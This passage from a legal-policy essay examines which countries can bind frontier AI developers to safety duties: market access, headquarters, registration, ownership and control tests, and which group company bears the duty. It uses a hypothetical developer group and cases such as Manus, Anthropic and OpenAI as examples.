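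The scope clause also has a less obvious limit, because it applies to each model separately. If Devco sells an older model in New York and runs a stronger one only in country D, the clause covers the older model. The stronger one is not developed, deployed or operating in New York, so on a natural reading Devco has no duties in New York for it. The reporting on internal use covers developers with engineers or servers in the state, and perhaps only those developers.

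A legislature could fix this by using its market to determine which developers are covered, then applying the duties to all of their models. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this. It would cover developers that operate in American or foreign commerce, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend their "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable on a new finding. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per day. The United States could enforce such an order abroad by fining the developer's American business until the developer obeyed. Other governments might well object that a few American customers are too weak a connection to justify an order about computers and engineers abroad.

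### Developers with no assets or staff in the territory

The lawyer John Eden raises a different objection in *New York's RAISE Act*. He considers a Chinese model that New Yorkers can use although its developer has no presence in the United States. The law covers the model, but Eden thinks the attorney general would have "no practical means" of obtaining records or collecting a fine. He worries that American developers would bear the cost of compliance while foreign rivals ignored the law. He was writing about the version signed in December 2025, but the final text added no special means of enforcement abroad.

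Laws that apply where a model is offered usually require foreign providers to appoint a local representative. Under the EU's AI Act, a foreign provider must appoint a representative established in the Union, by written mandate, before placing a general-purpose model on the EU market. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the required technical documents, keeps a copy for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If the representative has reason to believe that the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model carries systemic risk. The Korean law requires foreign companies above certain revenue or user thresholds to appoint a domestic agent, and treats the agent's breaches of duty as the company's own.

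A representative gives the regulator a local contact who receives letters and holds the documents. The EU Act does not make the representative liable for the provider's fines, so the regulator may be unable to collect them from the representative. A developer willing to ignore the law can also ignore the duty to appoint a representative. The requirement is therefore most useful for companies that broadly intend to comply, which probably includes most companies with paying customers.

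For the others, a state can act against businesses within its reach. In 2024, Congress prohibited app stores and hosting companies from distributing TikTok, with penalties that grew with the number of users. South Korea had some success with a milder approach in early 2025, after its privacy regulator raised concerns about the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. DeepSeek appointed a local agent and suspended new downloads from Korean app stores in February, then resumed them in late April after making changes. It had no Korean office, but it evidently wanted Korean users. The RAISE Act places no such duties on app stores or hosting companies.

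From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to pay for an annual audit by an independent firm with access to unredacted material. Unlike a state inspector, an auditor needs only the developer's consent to work in a foreign office, and a developer that wants to keep operating lawfully in Illinois has a commercial reason to give it.

Eden's point is strongest for models that anyone can download. Once copies are on computers around the world, the developer may earn nothing in New York and have nothing to lose there. The law is also weak here because its main penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A foreign developer with under $500 million in revenue would have to report safety incidents but would face no fine under that clause for failing to do so.

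I think his worry about unfair competition is overstated for companies that sell to businesses. Banks and hospitals are usually reluctant to buy from a supplier that is openly breaking the law. A foreign developer with large American sales will also have payments, contracts or partners that a court can reach.

### Developers that leave the market

A developer can also avoid the duties by no longer offering its model in the territory. Meta did something like this in 2024, when its licence for the Llama 3.2 models denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use the versions that process images. Anyone elsewhere could still download those versions, and a licence does not physically stop someone from copying the files into the EU.

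Withdrawal ends the developer's duties but may leave much of the danger in place. If Devco pulls out of F, criminals in another country can still use its model to attack hospitals in F, and a pathogen designed with the model can still spread there. F may even be worse off, because it no longer receives Devco's incident reports.

The best reply is that leaving a large market is expensive, while the duties are fairly cheap to meet and similar from place to place. Latham & Watkins advise that developers already complying in California and New York should need only modest adjustments for most of the Illinois law, apart from the audit. People in a country that Devco has left can also still read the safety framework it published for the countries where it stayed, as long as some large market still requires Devco to publish one.

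F could instead claim jurisdiction based on effects, as South Korea's law does, and keep regulating Devco after it has left. But it would struggle to enforce the claim, as European regulators have with Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from photographs online. The Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no customers or place of business in the EU and called the decision unenforceable. Other European authorities had already fined it without changing its behaviour, and the Dutch authority began considering whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable.

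### The example group under a market test

Suppose F copies New York's law but adds a duty to appoint a representative and a power to exclude models. The law covers Devco as soon as it offers its model to customers in F. F can require Devco to have a safety framework, report incidents and appoint a representative who holds copies of the documents. If Devco refuses, F can tell app stores and cloud companies in its territory to stop supplying the model.

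How much more F can demand depends on F's share of Devco's sales. If Devco has $5 billion in annual revenue and 2% of it comes from F, Devco would lose $100 million a year by leaving. It would be very unlikely to leave over $5 million in paperwork and testing, but it might if F demanded to inspect its most valuable trade secrets or to delay every release by six months.

Suppose Devco keeps a stronger model for its own engineers in D and runs it on the chips in E. F's copy of the New York law does not cover that model, because nobody develops, deploys or operates it in F. The test results and the managers who decide how to use the model are also in D.

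## Where the developer is registered or headquartered

Country D, where Devco's managers work, can impose safety duties on Devco's model through a rule that covers companies based in D. The rule can apply even if nobody outside the company has used the model and Devco has no customers, data centres or shareholders in D. But "based in" can mean several things, and under some of those meanings a company can easily change where it is based.

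### What "based in" can mean

A company is registered in the country, or the American state, under whose law its founders created it. Registering takes documents and a fee, and the company doesn't need to have staff there. ByteDance, for example, is registered in the Cayman Islands, though Chambers and Partners notes that its important operations are in China.

The principal place of business can mean where a company does most of its work, but American federal courts define it more narrowly. In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), the Supreme Court held that it is the "nerve center" from which a company's officers direct its activities, and that an office used only for board meetings would not qualify. Under that definition, it is the same as the company's actual headquarters. Under other definitions, the two can differ, for instance when most of the engineers work in one country and the chief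 executive in another.

Registration is the easiest to change. A company can merge into a new one registered elsewhere, or create a new parent company there, without moving any staff. It will need lawyers and probably a shareholder vote, and it may face a tax bill, because some countries tax companies that move their registration abroad. Moving the board and a dozen executives is harder but might take only a few months. Moving most of the work is hardest, since it means arranging offices, visas and schools for hundreds or thousands of people, some of whom will resign instead.

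A safety law based on registration alone would also have the odd effect of making Delaware one of the world's most important AI regulators, because OpenAI and Anthropic are registered there, though both are run from San Francisco. Delaware already played a small part in October 2025, when its attorney general and California's obtained safety commitments from OpenAI before letting it restructure. California's attorney general also obtained a promise that the company would stay in California.

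Drafters can list these links as alternatives instead of choosing one. Under the 2024 law against TikTok, a company counts as foreign if it is domiciled or headquartered in a foreign adversary country, has its principal place of business there, or is organised under that country's laws. A company must change all of these links to fall outside the definition, so registering elsewhere is not enough.

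### The case for headquarters

Much of what a safety regulator wants is at the headquarters, within reach of the home state's inspectors and courts. The executives who decide whether to release a model usually work there, so the regulator can question them and a court can punish them if they refuse to answer. Many records may be on servers abroad, but employees at headquarters can open them, and a judge can order those employees to do so. The company also needs bank accounts there to pay its staff, which makes a fine easier to collect.

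Headquarters is also a suitable basis for duties that are hard to enforce through data centres or market access, such as duties covering a model that only the developer's own engineers use. The state where the developer is headquartered can ask for that model's test results and interview the people who ran the tests.

Attaching duties to the place where a developer is registered or headquartered depends on the home state wanting to regulate. Most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, so other countries would rely on those two governments to write and enforce good rules. If the home state imposes strict duties, the developer may threaten to leave.

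### Whether a frontier developer can leave the United States

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that the threat to leave the country is mostly empty. It considers a company that wants to escape the American government's leverage altogether, which would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property abroad.

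American export controls cover advanced AI chips, and the president can tighten those controls without asking Congress. A company that ships its own chips abroad is exporting them, even if it doesn't sell them. It could hardly do this secretly, because smugglers typically move a few thousand chips at a time and a frontier developer would need to move millions. At 3,000 chips per shipment, each million would take more than 330 shipments.

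The International Emergency Economic Powers Act also lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Redwood Research thinks that powerful AI slipping out of American control would probably meet that condition. A company could hardly relocate without dealing with foreigners, so the president could use the Act to block the move even if the company left its chips behind. Breaking either set of rules is a crime.

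The essay argues that a court ruling against President Trump's tariffs does not apply here, because tariffs are taxes and these measures would be outright restrictions. A more serious legal problem is that the Act exempts "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they stopped the first attempt to ban TikTok. A developer sending a model abroad would surely argue that a file of numbers is information too, though that argument would not cover chips or money.

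A developer might then abandon its American assets and start again elsewhere. Redwood Research expects that it would lose its place at the frontier unless it was already far ahead. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centres in the United States. Redwood Research found no good estimates of where each developer's compute is, but Epoch AI's figure of 72% for the American share of recent compute also suggests that most of it is in the United States. Chip manufacturers abroad depend on American equipment and software, so Washington could press them to refuse the company's orders. Any bank that does business in the United States would also have to avoid dealing with the company. The staff would take some expertise with them, but probably too little to keep up with the rivals they had left behind.

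All of this depends on the government being willing to use its powers. Redwood Research expects Washington to block even a move to an allied country. It compares a frontier developer's departure to the weapons manufacturer Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada, and expects that the public and both parties would want to stop it. As evidence of official attitudes, it cites the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called AI dominance a "national security imperative", and the government's purchase of a 10% stake in the chip company Intel.

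The argument is convincing when a large developer faces a hostile president. Its weakest point is that it depends on the government wanting to stop the move. A sudden departure would cause alarm, but a developer could spend five years hiring mainly in London or Toronto without ever forcing the president to decide whether to intervene. The essay also predicts a backlash against gradual moves, but gives less evidence for it.

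The powers also belong to the federal government, while states have passed the main American safety laws so far. Nothing in the argument rules out a developer moving from San Francisco to Texas, and a president who dislikes state AI laws might welcome the move. The developer might still be subject to California's SB 53, which sets no clear territorial limit.

New companies are harder to keep in a country than established ones. A start-up with 40 researchers and no chips of its own has little that export controls can block. Its founders could also avoid having to move it by registering and running it abroad from the start. Redwood Research accepts that the measures probably would not stop individuals from leaving with their own money. The argument is also weaker for most other countries, since Canada or France, for example, could not cut a departing developer off from the world's chips and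 banks.

### Manus

China does not control the supply of advanced chips or the main international currency either, but it managed to undo the sale of Manus, a company that had already left the country. Manus should have been easy to move because it built its agent around other companies' language models and had no large training centre to leave behind.

Work on Manus reportedly began at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, which Chambers and Partners dates to April 2022. Its founder, Xiao Hong, still owned 28% of it in early 2025. A Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., followed around 2023, and press reports mention a possible holding company in the Cayman Islands. Manus opened to invited users around 6 March 2025. That spring it raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm.

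Manus moved to Singapore in the summer of 2025, almost immediately after the US Treasury raised questions about Benchmark's investment in the company, according to Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn't over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026). By December, it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million.

Meta acquired Manus on 29 December 2025 for a reported $2 billion to $2.5 billion. According to Fortune (2025), Meta said that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would end its services and operations in China. On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would assess whether the deal complied with Chinese rules, including those on export controls, data transfers and outbound investment. In March the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had advised two Manus executives not to leave China for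 the time being. The ministry said it was not aware of this.

On 27 April, China ordered the undoing of Meta's acquisition of Manus. According to the law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), the sale had closed by then and Meta had integrated Manus's operations.

The separation took about four months. In July, the Chinese technology company Tencent and two of Manus's early investors were discussing buying Manus back for at least $2 billion, according to China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta's Deal Falls Through* (2026). On 11 August, Manus confirmed the coming separation in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) and said it would delete data that some users had generated since the day of the acquisition, after giving them time to back it up. On 1 September, Manus announced that it was independent again, with its founders still in charge.

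In October, Manus's parent company raised more than US$500 million (S$639 million) from investors including Tencent. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) adds that Manus had reportedly considered a joint venture incorporated in China as a step towards a Hong Kong listing. Part of the company's legal structure may therefore end up back in China.

### How China reached a sale between foreign companies

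China applied its security review of foreign investment to the American company Meta's purchase of a company in Singapore. The review covers investment in China, so the authorities needed a way to treat the purchase as an investment in something Chinese.

China's Foreign Investment Law covers investment made "directly or indirectly". The review rules also cover indirect investment, and apply in fields such as key technologies when a foreign investor gains actual control. The Chinese disputes lawyer writing for Chambers and Partners believes the authorities saw Manus as a single Chinese project. If so, Meta gained indirect control of that project by buying the Singapore company. Meta's purchase prompted the review, but the legal basis was still the earlier work in China. The rules also allow the authorities to reverse an investment already made.

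In the commentary *The Meta-Manus deal*, Zhou (2026), a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, explains that an investor can have control here with less than half the shares. The investor only needs material influence over the board's decisions, or over the target's business decisions, personnel, finances or technology.

The published decision is only one sentence long and confirms very little of this. The lawyer's reading rests partly on the word "project", but that word is ambiguous. *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), the English report from the state news agency Xinhua, describes a ban on foreign investment in "the Manus acquisition project", where "project" may mean only the deal itself.

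The decision does not identify which companies, people, code or data the authorities counted as part of Manus. It also does not disclose whether they thought anyone had broken export or data rules, or what they would have done if the founder had sold his 28% of the Beijing company years earlier. Chinese law allows no appeal against a security review decision, so a court is unlikely to settle these questions. Another company with former engineers in Beijing cannot tell from this case how much connection is too much.

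### Whether relocation still works

Many people in the industry concluded that moving to Singapore no longer protects a company from Beijing. Semafor quotes Mohan Belani, a technology entrepreneur there, as saying founders had assumed that a company relocated through Singapore was no longer "beholden to China's requirements". Zhou also expects relocation to fail whenever the business remains, in substance, a Chinese strategic asset. Three other Chinese AI companies, Moonshot AI, StepFun and DeepRoute.ai, were reportedly considering dismantling their overseas holding structures.

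Others think Manus handled the move badly. Grace Shao, an analyst of Chinese AI, told Semafor that relocation should be a deliberate change in how a company operates, not a last-minute step. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, thought anyone in the business should have foreseen Beijing's anger at a sale to Meta. Manus agreed to the sale less than six months after leaving China. The online retailer Shein, which also has Chinese roots, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2021 and has not faced a similar order.

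Semafor says Manus reportedly obtained China's approval for the move, while China Money Network says it moved without any. If Beijing did approve the move, its objection was to the buyer. If it didn't, Manus may simply have skipped a step that a more careful company would have taken.

The timing favours the narrower view. China took no public action while Manus was an independent company in Singapore, and the published order cancelled the sale but did not require the company to return to China. China also had leverage here that it would not have over every company. Two Manus executives were apparently in China when officials took an interest in them, and Meta earns billions of dollars a year from advertisers in China. It would have been much harder for China to stop the sale of a developer with no people left in the country to a buyer that did no business there.

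Either way, China did not rely on a headquarters test. Such a test would have made Manus Singapore's responsibility from the summer of 2025.

### China's draft controls on AI exports

China's Manus order came after the company had moved and changed hands. Export controls on technology could let China intervene earlier. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to its export control list. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that 14 would be banned from export and 26 could be exported only with permission. The 14 include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data.

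The existing list did not clearly cover Manus, because the entry on speech technology and AI interfaces is limited to technology designed specifically for Chinese and minority languages. If the new controls had applied in 2025 and covered Manus's technology, sending its code from Beijing to Singapore could have required a licence, and China could have refused one before Meta was involved.

According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but exempts technology that is already public and access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A Chinese developer can therefore sell access to its model worldwide from Hangzhou without a licence, but might need one to move the model to a new headquarters abroad. This gives the developer a reason to stay in China, although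 the commerce ministry presents the controls as a way to protect national security and prevent misuse, such as AI that writes malicious software by itself.

Exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately, although public consultation on the draft ran until 15 November. Ting Peng, a Chinese trade lawyer quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), thinks registration could also affect cross-border investments and corporate deals. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), citing an account affiliated with state television, reports that within a week the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas.

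These controls can fail to keep safety duties in force. Once a developer releases a model's weights, the technology is public and the draft no longer covers it. The developer could then move abroad and keep working from its published model, although it would still need permission to take any restricted technology it had kept secret.

### Devco's headquarters in country D

Suppose Devco and its parent, Holdco, are both registered in country C, but Devco has its headquarters and 1,500 employees in country D. C could regulate Devco as a national, but would have nobody to question and no office to search. D could demand the test results for the stronger model that Devco uses internally, question the managers who approved it, and collect an unpaid fine from Devco's bank account. D would keep these powers if Devco registered elsewhere, provided that D's law applies to companies headquartered there.

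D would have much less power to stop Devco from leaving. The chips are in E and belong to Cloudco, so D cannot use export controls to keep them. The model is probably stored in E as well. D would have power only over Devco's people, offices and money.

Devco might start by moving its board and 12 executives to a new country, G, while everyone else stays in D. If D's law covers only companies directed from D, that move ends Devco's duties. D could prevent this by also covering any company that does a substantial part of its model development there. D would have a sound territorial basis for this rule, and Devco would have to move most of its engineers to avoid the duties.

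If Devco did move them all, D could still require it, for another five years, to report incidents involving any model it had developed in D. D would have good grounds for the rule because the work took place there, even if G objected. But whether D could collect a fine would depend on what Devco had left behind.

Even while Devco stays in D, its managers there answer to Holdco, and so to the founders in B. If a manager agreed to delay a release at the regulator's request, the founders could have that manager replaced without entering D.

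## What ownership and control mean, and how stakes are counted

The founders own only 15% of Holdco's shares, so their power over Devco's managers comes from their votes in Holdco. A law that bases safety duties on ownership therefore has to define "owner" and set a method for counting stakes held through other companies. In the example group, ordinary definitions and methods produce three different owners in two countries.

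### Five meanings of ownership

Legal title belongs to whoever appears on the company's share register. Suppose Holdco's register lists a bank in C as the holder of Fund's shares. The bank has legal title, but it passes every dividend on to Fund and would do the same with the proceeds of any sale of the shares. Fund has the economic share, which is a holder's portion of the company's profits and of its value in a sale.

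Voting power is a holder's portion of the votes at shareholder meetings. In many companies it matches the economic share, because each share has one vote. In Holdco, however, Fund has an economic share of 60% but only 30% of the votes.

A beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, whoever is named in its records. Suppose one of the founders votes his shares as a cousin abroad tells him to and gives her the dividends. The cousin is the beneficial owner, even though the founder formally holds the voting power. American securities law uses the term differently, for anyone with the power to vote or sell a share, even if someone else collects the profits.

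Control is the power to direct a company's decisions, and it does not require owning shares. If Devco gave a lender the right to appoint most of its board, the lender would control Devco without owning any of it.

### What the usual thresholds are for

Most laws on ownership set a percentage. Four are especially common.

| Threshold | Typical use | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Disclosure. In the United States, anyone with more than 5% of a class of voting shares in a listed company must report it | Non-voting shares, and most private companies |
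| 10% | Telling active foreign investors from passive ones. Statisticians count a stake with 10% of the votes as direct investment | An investor with 9% and a seat on the board |
| 25% | Banks' checks on their customers, and ownership registers | Five partners with 20% each |
| 50% | Deciding whether a company is a subsidiary, and sanctions rules such as the US Treasury's | Anyone who controls a company with a smaller stake |

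Low thresholds suit disclosure, because reporting a stake takes little effort and an unnecessary report does little harm. A rule that freezes a company's assets needs a higher threshold. Small differences in wording matter. If two investors each own exactly half of a company, both meet a test of "50% or more" but neither meets one of "more than 50%".

A fixed threshold also gives investors an incentive to keep their stakes below it. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, suspects that large technology companies have avoided controlling stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic only because control would "raise red flags", though this is a guess about their motives.

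### Three ways to count a chain

Fund owns 60% of Holdco, and Holdco owns 60% of Devco. The simplest way to work out Fund's stake in Devco is to multiply the two, which gives 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36, or 36%. The founders have 0.15 × 0.60, or 9%, and the dispersed investors have 15%. Cloudco holds its 40% directly. These stakes add up to 100%, and each is the holder's share of any profits Devco pays out. By this method, Cloudco is the largest owner and nobody has a majority.

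Multiplying the stakes along an ownership chain works well for measuring an owner's share of the profits, but not for measuring control. If Devco's shares have one vote each, Holdco can always outvote Cloudco, so whoever controls Holdco also controls Devco. The error grows with the length of the chain. An owner at the top of a chain of three 51% stakes has an economic share of about 13% in the bottom company, but can win every ordinary vote there.

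Another method treats a majority stake as full ownership and ignores minority stakes. Fund has most of Holdco's shares, so this method credits Fund with all of Holdco's 60% stake in Devco and the founders with none. If the law defines a majority by votes instead of shares, the method credits the founders with the whole 60% and Fund with none, although the founders' economic share is still 9%.

| Method | Fund (A) | Founders (B) | Cloudco (B) | Dispersed investors | Founders and Cloudco together |
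|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the shares | 36% | 9% | 40% | 15% | 49% |
| Treat a majority of shares as full ownership | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| Treat a majority of votes as full ownership | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0% | 100% |

### Adding holders together

The last column shows what happens if a law adds up stakes from the same country. Country B's total can be 40%, 49% or 100% of Devco. The 49% comes from multiplying the stakes, and a few small investors could push it past half. If some of the dispersed investors lived in B and together held 2% of Holdco, B's total would rise to 50.2%.

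Adding stakes together makes sense when the holders act together. The founders and Cloudco share a nationality, but Cloudco wants to charge Devco more for chips and the founders want Devco to pay less. Treating them as one owner would count them as a majority, although they have never made a decision together.

A US Commerce Department rule extends export restrictions from companies on a government list to other companies that they own. It adds the listed companies' stakes together and treats a total of 50% or more as full ownership. Kharon, which sells data for sanctions checks, gives an example in which two listed companies own 35% and 15% of a supplier. Their stakes total 50%, so the restrictions cover the supplier. If the supplier owns half of a subsidiary, the restrictions cover the subsidiary too, because the supplier's whole stake counts. Multiplying the stakes would give the listed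 companies only 25% of the subsidiary. The rule counts ownership and ignores control, so the founders' 55% of the votes in Holdco would make no difference. The government has suspended the rule until 10 January 2027.

Congress used a broader test in the 2024 law against TikTok. The law covers a company if people or companies from a foreign adversary country together own at least 20%, directly or indirectly, or if the company is subject to their direction or control. If a safety law used the same test for every country, Devco would count as A's company because of Fund's 36%, and as B's because of Cloudco's 40% and the founders' votes. Few owners will escape a test this broad, but it will often assign one company to several countries.

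### Who owns Anthropic

Anthropic, which listed its shares on 19 November 2026, has divided nearly all the things ownership can mean among different holders. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the listing, describes two special shares, neither of which gives any right to profits. One belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, and lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors. The other belongs to a company organised by Anthropic's seven co-founders and carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

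Most of Anthropic's economic value belongs to shareholders other than its founders. At the listing, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares (Lichtenberg, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, 2026). The founders together held 12.6% (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic IPO*, 2026). Amazon therefore has the largest economic share of these owners, while the founders have the most votes on general matters and the trust has the most power over the board.

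The trust's power and the founders' 50.1% apply to different decisions, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, so they should not be added together. The trust chooses most of the people who supervise management, but has no authority over strategy or daily business. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. If that is right, the founders have the better claim to be Anthropic's ultimate controllers for now.

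The founders could keep that position after giving away most of their wealth. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If all seven did so, their economic share would fall from 12.6% to about 2.5%, but the founders' company that holds the special share would still have 50.1% of the votes. The special share lapses once that company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders leave, so the ultimate controller could change without anyone selling a share.

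A 25% threshold works badly here. The founders' 50.1% comes to about 7% each if divided equally, so a law that counted each person separately might not treat anyone as an owner. Amazon's stake could also grow far larger and still stay under the threshold. Lichtenberg reports that it would rise to 23.6% if Amazon converted all its convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and ByteDance

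OpenAI runs its business through a company, OpenAI Group, which is under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, when the company restructured in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Microsoft was therefore the largest single owner by economic share. But the Foundation controls OpenAI Group because it appoints every director and can replace them at any time.

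The Foundation and Microsoft would both have met a 25% ownership test at that point, but either could have fallen below it without selling shares. If OpenAI increased its share count by 10% and neither bought any of the new shares, the Foundation would fall to 23.6% and Microsoft to 24.5%, though the Foundation would still appoint the whole board. OpenAI has raised more money since the restructuring, reportedly including $11 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), so the current percentages are probably different.

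The Foundation has no shareholders, so OpenAI has a clear ultimate parent but no beneficial owner in the ordinary sense of a person who owns the company through others. If a law required a person to be identified, the only candidates would be the Foundation's directors, who jointly control it without owning any of it.

Google DeepMind has a simpler structure. Google owns all of it and Alphabet owns all of Google, so every method of counting gives Alphabet, the ultimate parent, 100%. In early 2025, Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together had slightly more than half of its votes but a much smaller part of its value, because they held shares with ten votes each. A law that followed the chain to individuals would reach both founders, though neither had a majority alone. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a headquarters test would give the United Kingdom a claim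 that an ownership test would give to the United States.

ByteDance, which develops the Doubao AI models, described itself in 2023 as 60% owned by global investment firms, 20% by employees and 20% by its Chinese founder, Zhang Yiming. Zhang reportedly has more than half of the votes. Since 2021 a Chinese state-backed company has owned 1% of one of ByteDance's main subsidiaries in China, and it received one of the subsidiary's three board seats. That stake is trivial if you count only shares, but a board seat can give the state a good deal of influence.

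For Anthropic and OpenAI, the definition of ownership mainly affects which American organisation counts as the owner. For ByteDance, it could also change the owner's country. Under an economic test, ByteDance's owners would mostly be international investors, several of them American, while under a control test they would be a Chinese founder and perhaps the Chinese state.

### The case for ownership

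Ownership is attractive as a connecting factor mainly because it does not change when a developer relocates its activities. Devco could move its board, rent chips outside E or leave F's market without changing who holds the shares and votes in Holdco.

Placing duties on the ultimate owner can also let a regulator reach the people who make the decisions. A regulator in D can question only Devco's managers, while one in B can question the founders those managers answer to and, if its law allows, punish those founders.

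Regulation through owners can also reach the people who profit, and could give them a reason to care about safety before anything goes wrong. Shareholders gain from a successful model, but limited liability means they normally lose no more than their investment if it causes a disaster. Amazon had put about $18 billion into Anthropic by the time of the listing, and Lichtenberg valued Amazon's stake at about $161 billion. An investor in that position has much to gain from growth and would not bear most of the losses from a catastrophe.

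This case assumes that the owners stay where they are. Every chain of ownership ends with a person or an organisation, and the law must still link that owner to a country. For a person the link might be citizenship or residence, and for OpenAI's Foundation it might be registration or headquarters. Holdco's founders could move abroad much more easily than Devco could move 1,500 employees, and a rule based on residence would no longer cover the founders once they left.

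Ownership can also change quickly. Under an ownership test, Manus would have become an American responsibility when Meta bought it and ceased to be one when the deal was undone. The test would therefore be more stable for a developer whose founders mean to keep control than for a start-up looking for a buyer.

### Owners who have no say

Many owners have no power over the developer. Amazon and Google cannot vote their shares in Anthropic, and Fund cannot win a vote in Holdco. If a 10% economic share were enough to trigger safety duties, a foreign pension fund could bring a developer under the law of the fund's home country by buying non-voting shares, even if the developer had no staff, chips or customers there.

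A test based on control would avoid this result, but it would also leave out investors who profit without having a say in the company's decisions. Legislators who want to cover both these investors and the people in control need a separate test for each group, and probably separate duties. The law could require the founders to make Devco test a model, while Fund, which has no power to do that, might only have to disclose its stake or contribute to a compensation scheme.

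A developer with dispersed ownership might have 100,000 shareholders, none of whom owns more than 3%. Thresholds above that level would identify no owner, and in practice the managers would run the company. A legislature could add up the shareholders by nationality, but the company may not know who they all are, because brokers and banks often hold legal title for their customers. The totals could also change with a day's trading. A law based on ownership therefore needs a fallback for such companies, and the most natural one is headquarters.

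### Control without shares

Contracts can give someone control of a company in which they own no shares. Chinese internet groups with foreign investors have long relied on such contracts, because Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of some online businesses. Typically, Chinese citizens own the company that holds the licence, which lawyers call a variable interest entity, but sign contracts that give its profits and the power to run it to a subsidiary of a foreign holding company. The holding company then controls the licensed company without owning any of its shares, at least for as long as Chinese courts will enforce the contracts.

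A law can deal with this by defining control broadly, without a percentage, as China's investment review does with its test of material influence. A broad definition catches unusual arrangements, such as special shares and rights to appoint directors, but it makes the outcome harder to predict. Devco's lawyers can quickly calculate the 36% figure, but they could argue for months about whether Cloudco's influence is material.

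Dependence on a supplier is even harder to classify. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing capacity. In the first nine months of 2026, about 44% of Anthropic's revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that these companies might put their own or other customers' computing needs ahead of Anthropic's.

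These figures show that Amazon and Google have much more leverage over Anthropic than their non-voting shares suggest, but not that they control it. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, so the two companies account for less than a third of the total. A developer with several suppliers can use one's offer to bargain with another, at least when chips are not too scarce. The suppliers would also lose a very large customer if they demanded too much.

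Devco is in a weaker position because it depends on Cloudco alone. Cloudco has a minority of the votes in Devco, so a majority test would not treat it as the owner. But it could stop a training run by cutting off the chips, which Fund could not do despite owning most of Holdco. Cloudco could not order Devco to carry out a safety test or report an incident unless the lease gave it that right.

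## Which company in a group should owe the duty

Suppose Devco divides its business among three wholly owned subsidiaries. Trainco employs the engineers, rents the chips in E and trains the model. Modelco stores the finished weights. Saleco sells access to customers and collects the group's $5 billion a year. Devco sends Trainco only enough money each month to pay its bills. Companies often split up like this for ordinary tax or accounting reasons, without changing the work itself. But a safety law has to place its duties on a particular legal person, and each subsidiary has only part of what it would need to fulfil them.

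Trainco can test the model but can't stop Saleco from selling it. Modelco can protect the weights from thieves but may know little about what the model can do. Saleco will probably be the first to hear that a customer has misused the model, and it has the money to pay a fine. Devco can give orders to all three, though it may have done none of the work.

American and European laws put the duty on different companies. In California and New York, a frontier developer is a person who has trained the model or started to, which here means Trainco. The EU's AI Act puts its duties on the provider, which can be a company that has a model developed for it and markets the model under its own name, so the provider here is probably Saleco. A fine of 3% of turnover could cost Saleco $150 million, but Saleco would depend on Trainco for the test results.

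The American choice leaves some gaps. New York's RAISE Act gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when it determines that one has occurred or learns enough to believe so. If Saleco learns of an incident on Monday and tells Trainco on Friday, Trainco can argue that the 72 hours began on Friday. A developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model. Trainco could say that Saleco deployed the model, and Saleco could say that it never trained one. A court might find that Trainco deployed the model by making it available to Saleco, but the Act covers only making a model available to a third party, and leaves open whether a sister company counts.

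### Regulating the company instead of the model

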